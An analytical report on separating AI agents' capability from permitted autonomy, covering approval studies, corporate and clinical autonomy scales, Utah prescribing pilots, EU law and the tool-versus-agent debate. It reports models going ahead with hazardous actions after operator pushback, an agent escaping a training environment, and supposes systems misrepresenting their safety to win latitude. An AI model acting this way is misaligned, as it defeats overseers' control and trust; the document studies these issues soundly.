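OpenAI tested confirmation requests before it released Operator, a browser agent, in January 2025. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) lists model mistakes as one of three areas of risk. According to Sherwood News, Operator made mistakes in 13 of 100 sample tasks, such as emailing the wrong person or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder, and safeguards cut the rate by about 90%. The newsletter thezvi attributes the reduction to Operator asking for confirmation. If so, confirmations cut the same agent's mistakes from about 13 per 100 tasks to about one. That would require users to refuse nearly every mistaken action Operator showed them, whereas Yan's participants refused only 60% of overreaching actions.

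People may also prevent harm by being cautious, without understanding what is wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with hidden terms. Human supervision improved the results, largely because people ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But the supervisors had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they became less aware of the manipulation.

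### Approving work without checking it

How many errors people catch also depends on how visible the errors are. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code directly into the file. In a third of the tasks the code was correct, in a third it had a flaw that made an automatic check fail, and in the rest it had a flaw that the check didn't detect. The researchers had warned the participants that the check covered only basic functions.

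People readily noticed the flaws that made the check fail. They missed 43 of the 71 silent flaws, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who caught a silent flaw spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. The share caught rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference.

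A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent flaws that came directly after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, it is a problem for supervising reliable agents, whose visible failures are far apart.

The agent had the same freedom in every task, so the experiment can't show whether people check less when an agent does more. It measures missed errors, which are closer to harm than trust ratings are, although nobody used the faulty code. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) also keeps the approval step but changes how much 80 reviewers see about an action and its consequences.

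The information on the screen seems to matter. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners told interviewers that they don't always read the reasoning an agent displays, because there is too much of it or it takes too long. Approval prompts can also show too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of 290 reports of file problems to prompts that didn't make an action's effects clear. One example is a prompt that shows a command to run a script but not what the script does, which could leave even a careful reader with no basis for refusing.

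### When the model's own error rate changes

The experiments with human supervisors mostly concern the share of errors people catch. *SayDo* (2026) instead gives reason to doubt the risk formula's assumption of a constant error rate. It tested six models on 11 hazardous tasks in laboratory and household settings. The models' roles ranged from answering questions about what an imagined robot should do to controlling a simulated robot arm. The study measured how often each model went ahead with the hazardous action, including after an operator had pushed back.

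Across the six models, the rate rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the robot arm. Nearly all the increase came from the three open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download.

| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe when controlling the arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

The three closed-weight models showed no measurable increase. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% with no trend, and the GPT models never exceeded 10%.

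This experiment measures unsafe actions directly, though only in simulation, and tests the same models in chat and in control of the arm. However, more than autonomy changes between the two settings. A model controlling the arm also has a tool it lacked in chat and has to respond to what the arm does, so the increase could come from the new tool or from the unfamiliar kind of task. Whatever the cause, a developer who tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only in chat would have judged it about as safe as the GPT models and underestimated its rate of unsafe actions on the arm by a factor of 40.

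## How companies, medicine and law set permitted autonomy

Companies and regulators already have to decide how much an AI system may do alone, although few experiments can guide them. When they write down such a decision, they have to say how much it depends on the system's abilities and how much on other factors, such as the damage a mistake would do.

### ExxonMobil's two scales

The oil company ExxonMobil rates an AI agent's capability and its permitted autonomy separately. Six of its staff describe the scheme in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They added it to a review process, with a risk questionnaire and trained advisers, that the company had used for two years on other AI projects.

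| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning, like a tool | "Hands on": does one small task each time a person calls on it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide, like an adviser | "Instructions on": gives advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define, like a junior operator | "Eyes on": acts under supervision; an action needs approval, a way to undo it or another safeguard |
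| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work towards a goal, like a senior operator | "Mind on": works within goals and limits that people set in advance, without approval for each action |
| 5 | Also monitors itself and adapts, and can run a whole operation, like a plant manager | "Mind off": makes decisions within the organisation's policies, with no routine supervision |

Reviewers start with the capability level, which sets the highest autonomy level they can consider. A C4 system, for example, can run at A4 or below. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given how much harm the system could do, whether people could reverse it, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist. If it isn't, they consider a lower level. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the system before using it. The ExxonMobil staff expect most applications to run at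 A1 to A3.

One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. When someone asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent has one specialised agent look for gaps, another search the logs for the cause and a third start a repair job. Each specialised agent would rate C3 by itself. The whole system rates C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates them, but it doesn't monitor itself and adapt, which C5 requires.

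ExxonMobil runs this system at A3, so a person approves the consequential repairs. A badly chosen repair could corrupt data that depends on the repaired data, introduce unnoticed faults, or waste computing power. The company let the system do more than give advice because staff can check its results against reliable records, each agent's chain of reasoning is short, and people can undo the repairs. The last reason is weaker than it sounds, because people can undo silent data corruption only after somebody notices it.

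Another system advises engineers who run oil and gas wells and must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It searches databases and operating procedures, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes. It rates C3 because it sends each question to one specialist agent and doesn't plan open-ended work. ExxonMobil could have run it at A3 but limits it to A2, where it advises and the engineers take every action. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, a part of the wrong size is very hard to replace once it is in a well, and interpreting the evidence often takes an experienced engineer.

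ExxonMobil expects its engineers to catch a bad recommendation before it does harm. The lack of an independent record is one reason for keeping an engineer in charge, but it also makes the engineer's check less reliable. The company partly compensates with conventional software that tests the agent's reasoning, for example against the physics of the equipment.

In both cases the permitted autonomy level is one below the capability level. Subtracting one from every capability rating would have produced the same two decisions, so the cases don't prove that the scales vary independently. A better argument is that ExxonMobil could move the data-repair system between A2 and A3 as the company's backup arrangements improve or deteriorate, without rating the system's capability again. The record would then show a change in the company's assessment of the risk, but not of the system's abilities.

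### Problems with the capability ceiling

ExxonMobil's capability levels describe which kinds of work a system can do, not how reliably it does that work. Two systems that plan open-ended work could both rate C4, and so be considered for A4, even if one succeeds 99% of the time and the other 70%. The ceiling that a capability level places on autonomy therefore gives little assurance that a system can handle that much autonomy. The company does consider reliability elsewhere. In the data-repair system, for example, it limits most chains of reasoning to three or four steps because language models become unreliable over longer ones.

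The ceiling can also be too strict. The ExxonMobil staff write that a less capable system may have more freedom if its scope is tightly limited, but their table restricts C1 systems to A1, where a person has to start every action. Applied literally, the table would bar a thermostat from running unattended, because a thermostat can't plan or reason. It makes more sense to set a ceiling for a particular job than for a whole system.

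The A3 level includes agents with very different amounts of independence. One agent may ask for approval before every action, while another never asks but makes only changes that people can undo. Safin and Balta avoid grouping these together by treating reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on the tools and what it would take to undo it. They use the autonomy level to record who authorises the action. Their approach is clearer because it would show whether a company had made an agent safer by supervising it more closely or by buying better backups.

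ExxonMobil's staff assessed their own company's systems, and they don't report how many errors either system made or how many of them supervisors caught. They leave the question of whether different teams would assign the same levels to future work. The cases therefore show that a large company can use two scales to reach and explain a decision, but not that the scales made its decisions safer.

### Rating each clinical task

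A hospital may want the same AI system to act alone on one task and only give advice on another, so a single autonomy level for the whole system would be misleading. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes rating each combination of task and action within its workflow. The scale has five levels, illustrated here with invented examples from the treatment of high blood pressure. The labels resemble ExxonMobil's, but the levels are different.

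| Clinical level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Lists the patient's recent readings |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggests a higher dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares a prescription for a doctor to authorise |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Renews a prescription within set limits, with no doctor authorising that renewal |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts the treatment over several months as new readings arrive |

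Liu and Liu emphasise two boundaries. The first is between A1 and A2, where the system starts to prepare actions that a computer can carry out, so a single click may be all that separates a draft from a prescription. At A2, they require a person to give explicit and informed authorisation for each case. The second boundary is between A2 and A3, where the system can begin to act without anyone authorising the individual case at the time.

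The word "informed" matters because a doctor could sign forty prepared prescriptions without reading them. The hospital's rules would put the task at A2, but the system would in effect be working at A3.

The clinical levels record who authorises an action and do not rate the system's performance. An "autonomy safety case" justifies each grant of authority with evidence of performance from the setting where the system will work, and describes the remaining risks. A separate document, the "automation scope of practice", records what the system may do and under what conditions. If those conditions no longer hold, the hospital can withhold, reduce or suspend the system's authority.

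Liu and Liu's method separates capability from permission more completely than ExxonMobil's scheme does, and it has no general capability level that caps permission. A thermostat would need only evidence that it controls temperature reliably. The main drawback is paperwork, because a hospital that uses one system for thirty kinds of action may need thirty ratings, each with its own evidence. Liu and Liu apply the levels to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios. These examples show how to classify an action, but not that delegating it is safe. They also call for independent tests of whether assessors agree and how much work the method takes, and they stress that a hospital may have good reason to stay at A1 or A2.

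### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. A patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the system chooses a treatment. The company described three stages in a blog post quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| Stage | Patients and minimum length | What physicians do |
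|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100, over at least four weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500, over at least eight weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different details, with one physician approving prescriptions in stage 1, daily reviews in stage 2 and weekly reviews of a sample in stage 3. The accounts agree on the main change: after the first 100 patients, the AI can prescribe before a physician has seen the case. This moves prescribing from A2 to A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. Prescribing stays at A3 when physicians later review a sample instead of every case, although they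 are then considerably less likely to notice a mistake.

To move to the next stage, the AI must reach the required number of patients, physicians must have agreed with it at least 95% of the time, no patient may have had a serious adverse event, and Utah must approve the move in writing. The state thus requires evidence of capability before granting more autonomy, but decides separately whether to grant it. A system could pass every test and still stay in stage 1 if the state refused permission.

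One hundred patients provide a reasonable test of agreement. If physicians would agree with 90% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, there is only about a 6% chance that they would agree with 95 or more of the first 100. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its system's earlier recommendations. With a long-run rate of exactly 96%, the system would still have about a one in five chance of missing the target through bad luck. (These figures assume one prescription per patient and independent cases.)

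The same number of patients is much too small to test for rare harm. A treatment that seriously harmed 3% of patients would have about a 5% chance of harming none of the first 100:

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

Serious harm from acne creams is probably far rarer than that, so a clean record in stage 1 would be weak evidence that the AI is safe. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of whether a prescription was right. Physicians who see the AI's choice first may accept it too readily. The state could test for this by planting some wrong prescriptions.

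In stage 3, if the AI wrote ten wrong prescriptions in a month and none caused a reported side effect, a random 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of including none of them. Limits on what the AI can prescribe may therefore protect patients more than the reviews do. The system can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne, so any harm from a wrong choice is likely to be fairly mild.

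An earlier pilot in Utah allows an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Utah's AI office says the system may not start new prescriptions, change treatment plans or handle controlled substances. Nolla Health's system may start a prescription, but only for a much less dangerous group of drugs. A single autonomy level for "AI that prescribes" would hide this difference, which supports Liu and Liu's proposal to rate each task and action.

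The Doctronic pilot also shows how far permission can lag behind what a system does. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI was doing all the work in the first phase, but doctors still had to review it. Results from the first five months suggested that the AI generally agreed with physicians, although the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. The state's AI office has since begun an independent review, which seems wise because a company that wants less supervision has an interest in reporting high agreement.

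A state's permission may not be enough either, because federal law can set a stricter limit on a system's autonomy. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. The acne system may count as a medical device that needs federal approval, and federal law may reserve prescribing for licensed people.

### Autonomy in the EU AI Act

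The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the Act to explain that a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, regardless of how its developer puts it on the market. This definition resembles DeepMind's principle of rating potential rather than deployment.

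The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for models on developers whose models carry "systemic risk". A model can qualify by having "high-impact capabilities", which *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk if it has equivalent "capabilities or an impact", after considering the criteria in Annex XIII.

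The annex, as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, begins with facts about the model and its training, such as the number of parameters and the amount of data and computing power used. Point (e) covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The European Commission says in its guidance on agents that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation.

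Including autonomy among the capabilities makes sense if it means a model's capacity to act on its own, which testers can measure before anyone builds a product. It makes much less sense if the Commission takes autonomy to mean permission to act without approval. A developer could then lower its model's rating by making its own product require approval before each action, even though other companies could build products on the same model without that requirement. The text doesn't specify which meaning applies, but a regulator that wanted to prevent this evasion would have to choose capacity.

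Access to tools raises a similar problem. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, lists "the tools it has access to" alongside a model's autonomy and number of users. But a customer could change a model's access the day after its designation by connecting it to a payment system. A model's skill at using tools would be a more stable criterion, and access would be better suited to assessing a particular system.

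Combining these measures helps the Commission decide whether a model could cause harm on a large scale. A moderately capable model with many users and powerful tools might do so, and a rule based on capability alone would miss it. The criteria will matter most for models below the computing threshold, since the Act already presumes that models above it have high-impact capabilities. However, a regulator who combines measures should still record each one separately. Otherwise a developer can't tell whether removing a tool, adding supervision or retraining the model would change the decision.

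The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, divides the sources of systemic risk more clearly, into a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. Under this division, the ability to work alone is a capability, a tendency to exceed instructions is a propensity, and tool access and human oversight fit best among the affordances. All three played a part in Anthropic's cybersecurity-test incidents. But the code has no separate category for permitted autonomy, which makes it easy to confuse an agent's access to a tool with its authority to use the tool unsupervised.

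### High-risk uses

The Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their purpose. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a machine, or because its use is on a list that includes several kinds of law enforcement work. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and make human oversight possible.

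Neither a capability level nor an autonomy level determines the risk category. A clinical agent that only suggests diagnoses can be high-risk if its intended purpose makes it a medical device, even though it never treats anyone. This avoids assuming that advice is harmless, but the category doesn't distinguish an agent that suggests a diagnosis from one that orders treatment based on it. The oversight arrangements have to address that difference, and a scale like Liu and Liu's could help a hospital specify which actions need authorisation.

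Rules based on intended purpose are hard to apply to general-purpose agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk category by stating an intended use that isn't on the high-risk list, or whether authorities can consider how people actually use the agent. Suppose a company sells an assistant for scheduling meetings, and a police force uses it to assess evidence. That use might make the assistant high-risk even though the provider's stated purpose would not. Autonomy raises the same difficulty, since an agent's instructions may limit it to drafting messages while its users routinely let it send them.

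Safin and Balta describe the law as limiting both dimensions of an agent's design in regulated work in general. Data protection law restricts what information an agent can access, and other rules reserve certain decisions for people. Both limits still apply when the model is more capable. A public official may have to sign a benefit decision even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the official in tests, because the person affected is entitled to an accountable decision-maker as well as an accurate decision.

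### Liability

Autonomy matters to liability because it is unfair to blame people for actions they had no chance to prevent. In *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) therefore classify AI agents by autonomy for liability purposes, and look for lessons in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024.

That Act separates capability from permission quite well. A car must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the government must also authorise it as self-driving. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is not criminally responsible for the way it drives. The driver of an unauthorised car remains responsible, even if the car could drive itself perfectly.

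Cars are an imperfect comparison for AI agents, because a car's manufacturer usually controls the software, the sensors and the conditions in which it can drive itself. With an AI agent, one company may train the model, another may build the product, and a customer may add tools and switch off the approval step. If the agent then deletes the customer's records, its autonomy level at the time doesn't show who was at fault. A court would also want to know who chose that level and whether the model was good enough for it.

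A liability rule based on autonomous capacity would tend to place blame on whoever made the most capable model, even if a customer had insisted on approving each action and then approved a deletion without reading it. A rule based on permitted autonomy could place more responsibility on whoever removed the approval step. That seems fairer, as long as the customer knew what the model could and couldn't do. If the product's developer had advertised the agent as safe to leave alone when the developer's own tests showed otherwise, the developer should bear more of the blame. A court can identify this kind of fault only by comparing the autonomy someone permitted with the capability shown in tests, and a single scale would hide the mismatch.

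*Separating Capability from Permission* lists the classification by Soder and colleagues among approaches that often confuse ability with authority, or that rely on one dimension without a way to reach decisions. This criticism is too broad, since the same group includes the user-role scale, which explicitly treats autonomy as a design choice. A single dimension may also be enough to decide who should answer a claim first, leaving the details of fault for later. ExxonMobil's problem is simpler because it usually answers for its own agents, whatever level of autonomy it gives them.

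Utah's agreements address liability without using an autonomy scale. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves an injured patient's right to seek compensation from Doctronic. That right doesn't settle who was at fault, and Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, called the contract murky about the company's accountability for prescribing errors, TechTarget reports.

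For the acne pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla Health from using its terms of service to disclaim or limit its liability for harm from the AI's outputs. This applies in all three stages, even when physicians have approved the prescriptions. A court might still have to divide the blame in stage 1 between the company and the two physicians who approved a harmful prescription, whereas in stage 2 no physician would have seen the prescription before the patient did.

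## Whether low autonomy can last as capability grows

Utah can keep a prescribing AI in the first stage of its pilot however well the system performs, and ExxonMobil can keep approving its data-repair agents' work after the agents no longer need approval. So at any given moment, the autonomy a system is allowed doesn't have to match its capability. A long-standing objection is that this holds in principle but not over time, because as systems improve, anyone who keeps them at a low autonomy level will give up more and more by doing so, and may eventually be unable to keep them there.

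### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

People debated this question long before companies sold AI agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided possible very capable AI systems into four types. The last column of the table loosely matches these types to the later autonomy scales.

| Type | What it does | Nearest later level |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | DeepMind's consultant |
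| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next one | User-role level 4 or 5 while it works |
| Sovereign | Pursues broad, long-term aims without waiting for commands | User-role level 5, with a much wider remit |
| Tool | Works like ordinary software, with no goals of its own | DeepMind's tool or consultant |

Oracles, genies and sovereigns differ mainly in what their owners let them do. A tool differs from an oracle in how it works. An oracle can be an agent that its owners have confined to answering questions, and it may still choose its answers to bring about some outcome. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen first published in 2016, lists some of the problems. An oracle might steer users towards easy questions, or favour changes that make the world simpler and so easier to predict. An owner could also misuse an oracle that worked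 perfectly.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. His main example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it only scores the possible routes and displays the best one. He can then take that route, change the settings or ignore it.

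Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. He thought programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson, for example, gave answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with their scores. Karnofsky expected AGI to work as a tool by default, and thought such a tool would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

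Karnofsky's calculation step contains the capability, and the steps after it depend on what the AI is permitted to do. But the scheme relies on people getting a fair summary of each plan. *Tools versus agents* imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering and getting two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anybody can choose between those. But Gwern passes on an objection from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary may leave out a plan's main drawback or make the plan look as attractive as possible. The person who formally makes the decision can then approve a disastrous plan.

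Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, didn't accept that tool AI was a new category. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he called such systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". The term rightly emphasizes planning, because a system that plans well has most of what an agent needs, whether or not it carries out the plan.

Those objections concern how safe a tool would be. A more important objection for the autonomy scales is that people won't keep using AI systems as tools. Low autonomy could end in four ways: competition rewards autonomy, users relax their settings, outsiders choose settings that the maker can't control, and very capable systems may influence how much latitude they get. Any one of these could be enough in a particular case, so a good reply to one doesn't answer the other three.

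### Competition

Gwern argues that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, partly because checking takes time. Suppose an AI takes 90 minutes to prepare a piece of work and a person takes 10 minutes to review it. If the AI's part takes $t$, the review takes $r$, and a better model does its part $s$ times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{t + r}{t/s + r}$$

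This speedup can never exceed $(t + r)/r$, which is 10 in the example. (Computer scientists call the principle Amdahl's law.) With the original model, dropping the review would save 10% of the time. With a model ten times as fast, the job takes 19 minutes, and dropping the review would save more than half of it. The faster model still isn't permitted to skip the review, which takes as long as before but is now a much larger share of the total time.

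In high-frequency trading, human oversight is already too slow. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a firm's decisions, better software can at most double its trading speed. Gwern thinks this is why the Knight Capital disaster was unsurprising, since no profitable firm in that business could have many people checking its orders before they were placed.

Chess shows that keeping a person involved may eventually reduce quality as well as speed. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the people mostly picked among moves their programs suggested, and no longer needed to be grandmasters. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human contribution has since shrunk largely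 to preparing openings. However, chess is a favourable case for the argument because, unlike with a benefit decision or a prescription, there is an undisputed winner, a bad move loses only a game, and nobody is entitled to have a person choose the move.

Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system learn. A system that picks which examples to study, which part of an input to focus on, or which experiment to run next can learn more from the same data. And since an agent can always decline to act, it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it learns when acting doesn't help.

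This part of the argument is weaker than it seems, because most of Gwern's examples are choices made inside a computation or during training, and a developer can allow those without letting the finished system send an email. A system can choose training examples with no more permitted autonomy than Google Maps has. The argument is stronger for learning by acting in the world, such as running a laboratory or a business, because a system that only advises gets less feedback and gets it later.

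Several things can weaken the pressure to give AI systems more autonomy. For some problems, such as sudoku, people can check an answer far more easily than they can find it, so review needn't become a bottleneck. An enforced rule that applies to every competitor removes the advantage of granting more autonomy than the others. There are also options between a tool and a fully autonomous agent. A company that can't afford staff to approve each refund might let an agent issue refunds of up to £50, and never have a reason to give it more autonomy. Gwern accepts that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

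Commercial pressure to make AI more autonomous has been strong so far. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies build agents because customers want them and it makes business sense. The thirty products in the AI Agent Index support this, but they show only that customers want more autonomy than a chatbot has, not that they want as much as possible.

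Companies do sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. These sacrifices are real but short. OpenAI also calls for shared rules, arguing that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, and so concedes most of Gwern's point about competition.

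### Settings that the maker doesn't control

Competition pushes companies to give AI systems more autonomy, but individual users may loosen their own settings without that pressure. Claude Code's users, for example, approved more actions automatically as they gained experience. An employer can lock the settings, and a regulator can require a person's signature, but neither can make the person read what they sign.

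Users can even give up control without changing a setting. A navigation app doesn't steer the car, so it sits near the bottom of any autonomy scale. But Gwern points out that many drivers follow it, and that the resulting traffic patterns can make driving in an area worse for everyone. A driver who never questions the route has almost no part in choosing it, even though the app has no more permission than before.

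A model's maker has a harder time restraining outside developers than its own customers, and those developers can make the model more autonomous than the maker did. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that answered messages. About two weeks later, an independent programmer published AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it set itself tasks and carried them out. AutoGPT often got stuck, as DeepMind's claim that greater capability unlocks greater autonomy would predict.

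The maker's ability to keep autonomy low depends on how it supplies the model. In its own product, the maker decides which actions need a person's approval. If developers reach the model through an online interface, the maker can set terms of use, look for violations and close accounts, though it may not be able to tell whether a person is checking the results. If the maker publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone with suitable computers can run the model with any tools and no approval step. The maker can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can retrain it to remove behaviors such as asking before it acts.

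For open weights, then, a low autonomy level can be a property of a product but not of the model itself. The best reply is that an agent also needs other people's services. It can't move money without an account or change a hospital's records without a login, so banks and hospitals can insist on their own checks, whichever model the agent uses. These checks protect institutions that control access carefully, but they do much less for people who receive fraudulent messages, because they have no access controls to set.

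A rating of permitted autonomy is useful to a company that runs an agent, but nearly useless to one that publishes a model's weights. That company has to consider the model's autonomous capacity instead.

### Systems that affect their own latitude

In the three cases above, people decide to allow more autonomy, or stop paying attention. The remaining possibility is that the system itself affects the decision, which needn't involve any bad intention. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool AI that is told to find the best plan for reaching a goal with the resources available. The AI is itself one of those resources, and it is fast and capable, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. A logistics manager who asks how to cut delivery times could get the honest answer that the system should schedule the lorries itself.

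This version is fairly mild because the manager can still refuse. A more worrying case is a system that pursues its own aims and presents itself as safer or more dependable than it is. Its record would be poor evidence for relaxing control, since the people deciding on its permissions would be relying on information it had helped to shape. Permission would then depend partly on capability, because a more capable system would be better at obtaining it.

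Researchers disagree about how likely low autonomy is to last as capability grows. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that wanting docile tools isn't enough for engineers to get them, because AIs become more driven as training makes them more effective. That may be a tendency, but it isn't a fixed law. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, two newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 did, so later models can behave better in at least some respects. Controls outside the model, such as a payment system that blocks unauthorised payments, would hold against a persuasive model only if the people who run the controls don't take the model's advice about when to switch them off.

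If autonomy will eventually rise anyway, keeping it low for a while could make matters worse. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that language models used as tools aren't an existential threat in themselves but would give later agents a head start, because those agents could use all the planning ability built up in the meantime. It suggests, as one possible conclusion, speeding up research on agents and slowing down work on planners. That advice assumes restraint will fail and leaves out what people might do with the extra time, such as learning to monitor agents. But the post identifies a real weakness in any plan to keep autonomy low while capability rises freely. If the plan fails later, it could do more damage because the agents would have more capability to draw on.

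### Which systems to avoid building

One response is to rule out the top of the autonomy scale, as Margaret Mitchell and colleagues do in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They favour systems that leave some control with a person. The paper ranks systems by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, decides which tools to call and how, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

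The proposal relies on developers being able to stop one level below full autonomy and stay there. That boundary is hard to locate because coding agents now write and run new code all day. Whether they count as fully autonomous depends on how much weight one gives to their limits, such as a protected folder or a list of forbidden commands. The proposal is also a recommendation to developers, and anyone who holds a model's open weights can ignore it.

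In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow much more freedom for systems that lack at least one of the three. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at predicting protein structures but is neither general nor autonomous, and a driverless car is autonomous but does only one job. The scheme resembles DeepMind's two scales but measures generality separately, and it explains better than either scale alone why a general model deserves more caution once it can act on its own.

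Keeping autonomy low is difficult because, of autonomy, generality and intelligence, autonomy is the easiest for somebody else to add. Making a narrow system general would take a great deal of new training, but AutoGPT made a language model more autonomous with only a loop and some tools. Aguirre would "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence by limiting computing power, which doesn't rely on keeping autonomy low. His example caps training at $10^{27}$ operations per model and running a model at $10^{20}$ operations per second. The training cap is 100 times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. In the example, the US government first asks every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses chips made there to stop training runs that might exceed the cap.

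The counting rules also address attempts to get round the cap by training a small model on the output of a large one. The computation used for the large model counts towards the small model's total. So although Aguirre defines the danger partly by autonomy, he would prevent it mostly by limiting capability.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a highly capable but non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would form theories to explain data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would account for uncertainty. This design is closer to Karnofsky's tool than to a confined oracle, because the system is meant to have no goals that its answers could serve. It could also check the actions other AI agents propose, estimating how likely each is to cause harm and blocking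 those that are too risky.

A design with no goals would be a more durable safeguard than an approval step, which anyone with access to the settings can remove. But a person could still build an agent around a Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and automatically carrying out the answer. The proposal therefore assumes both that researchers can build a very capable system that isn't an agent and that its owners will prevent others from turning it into one. Gwern's argument also gives reason to doubt that a system that never acts would be good enough to compete.

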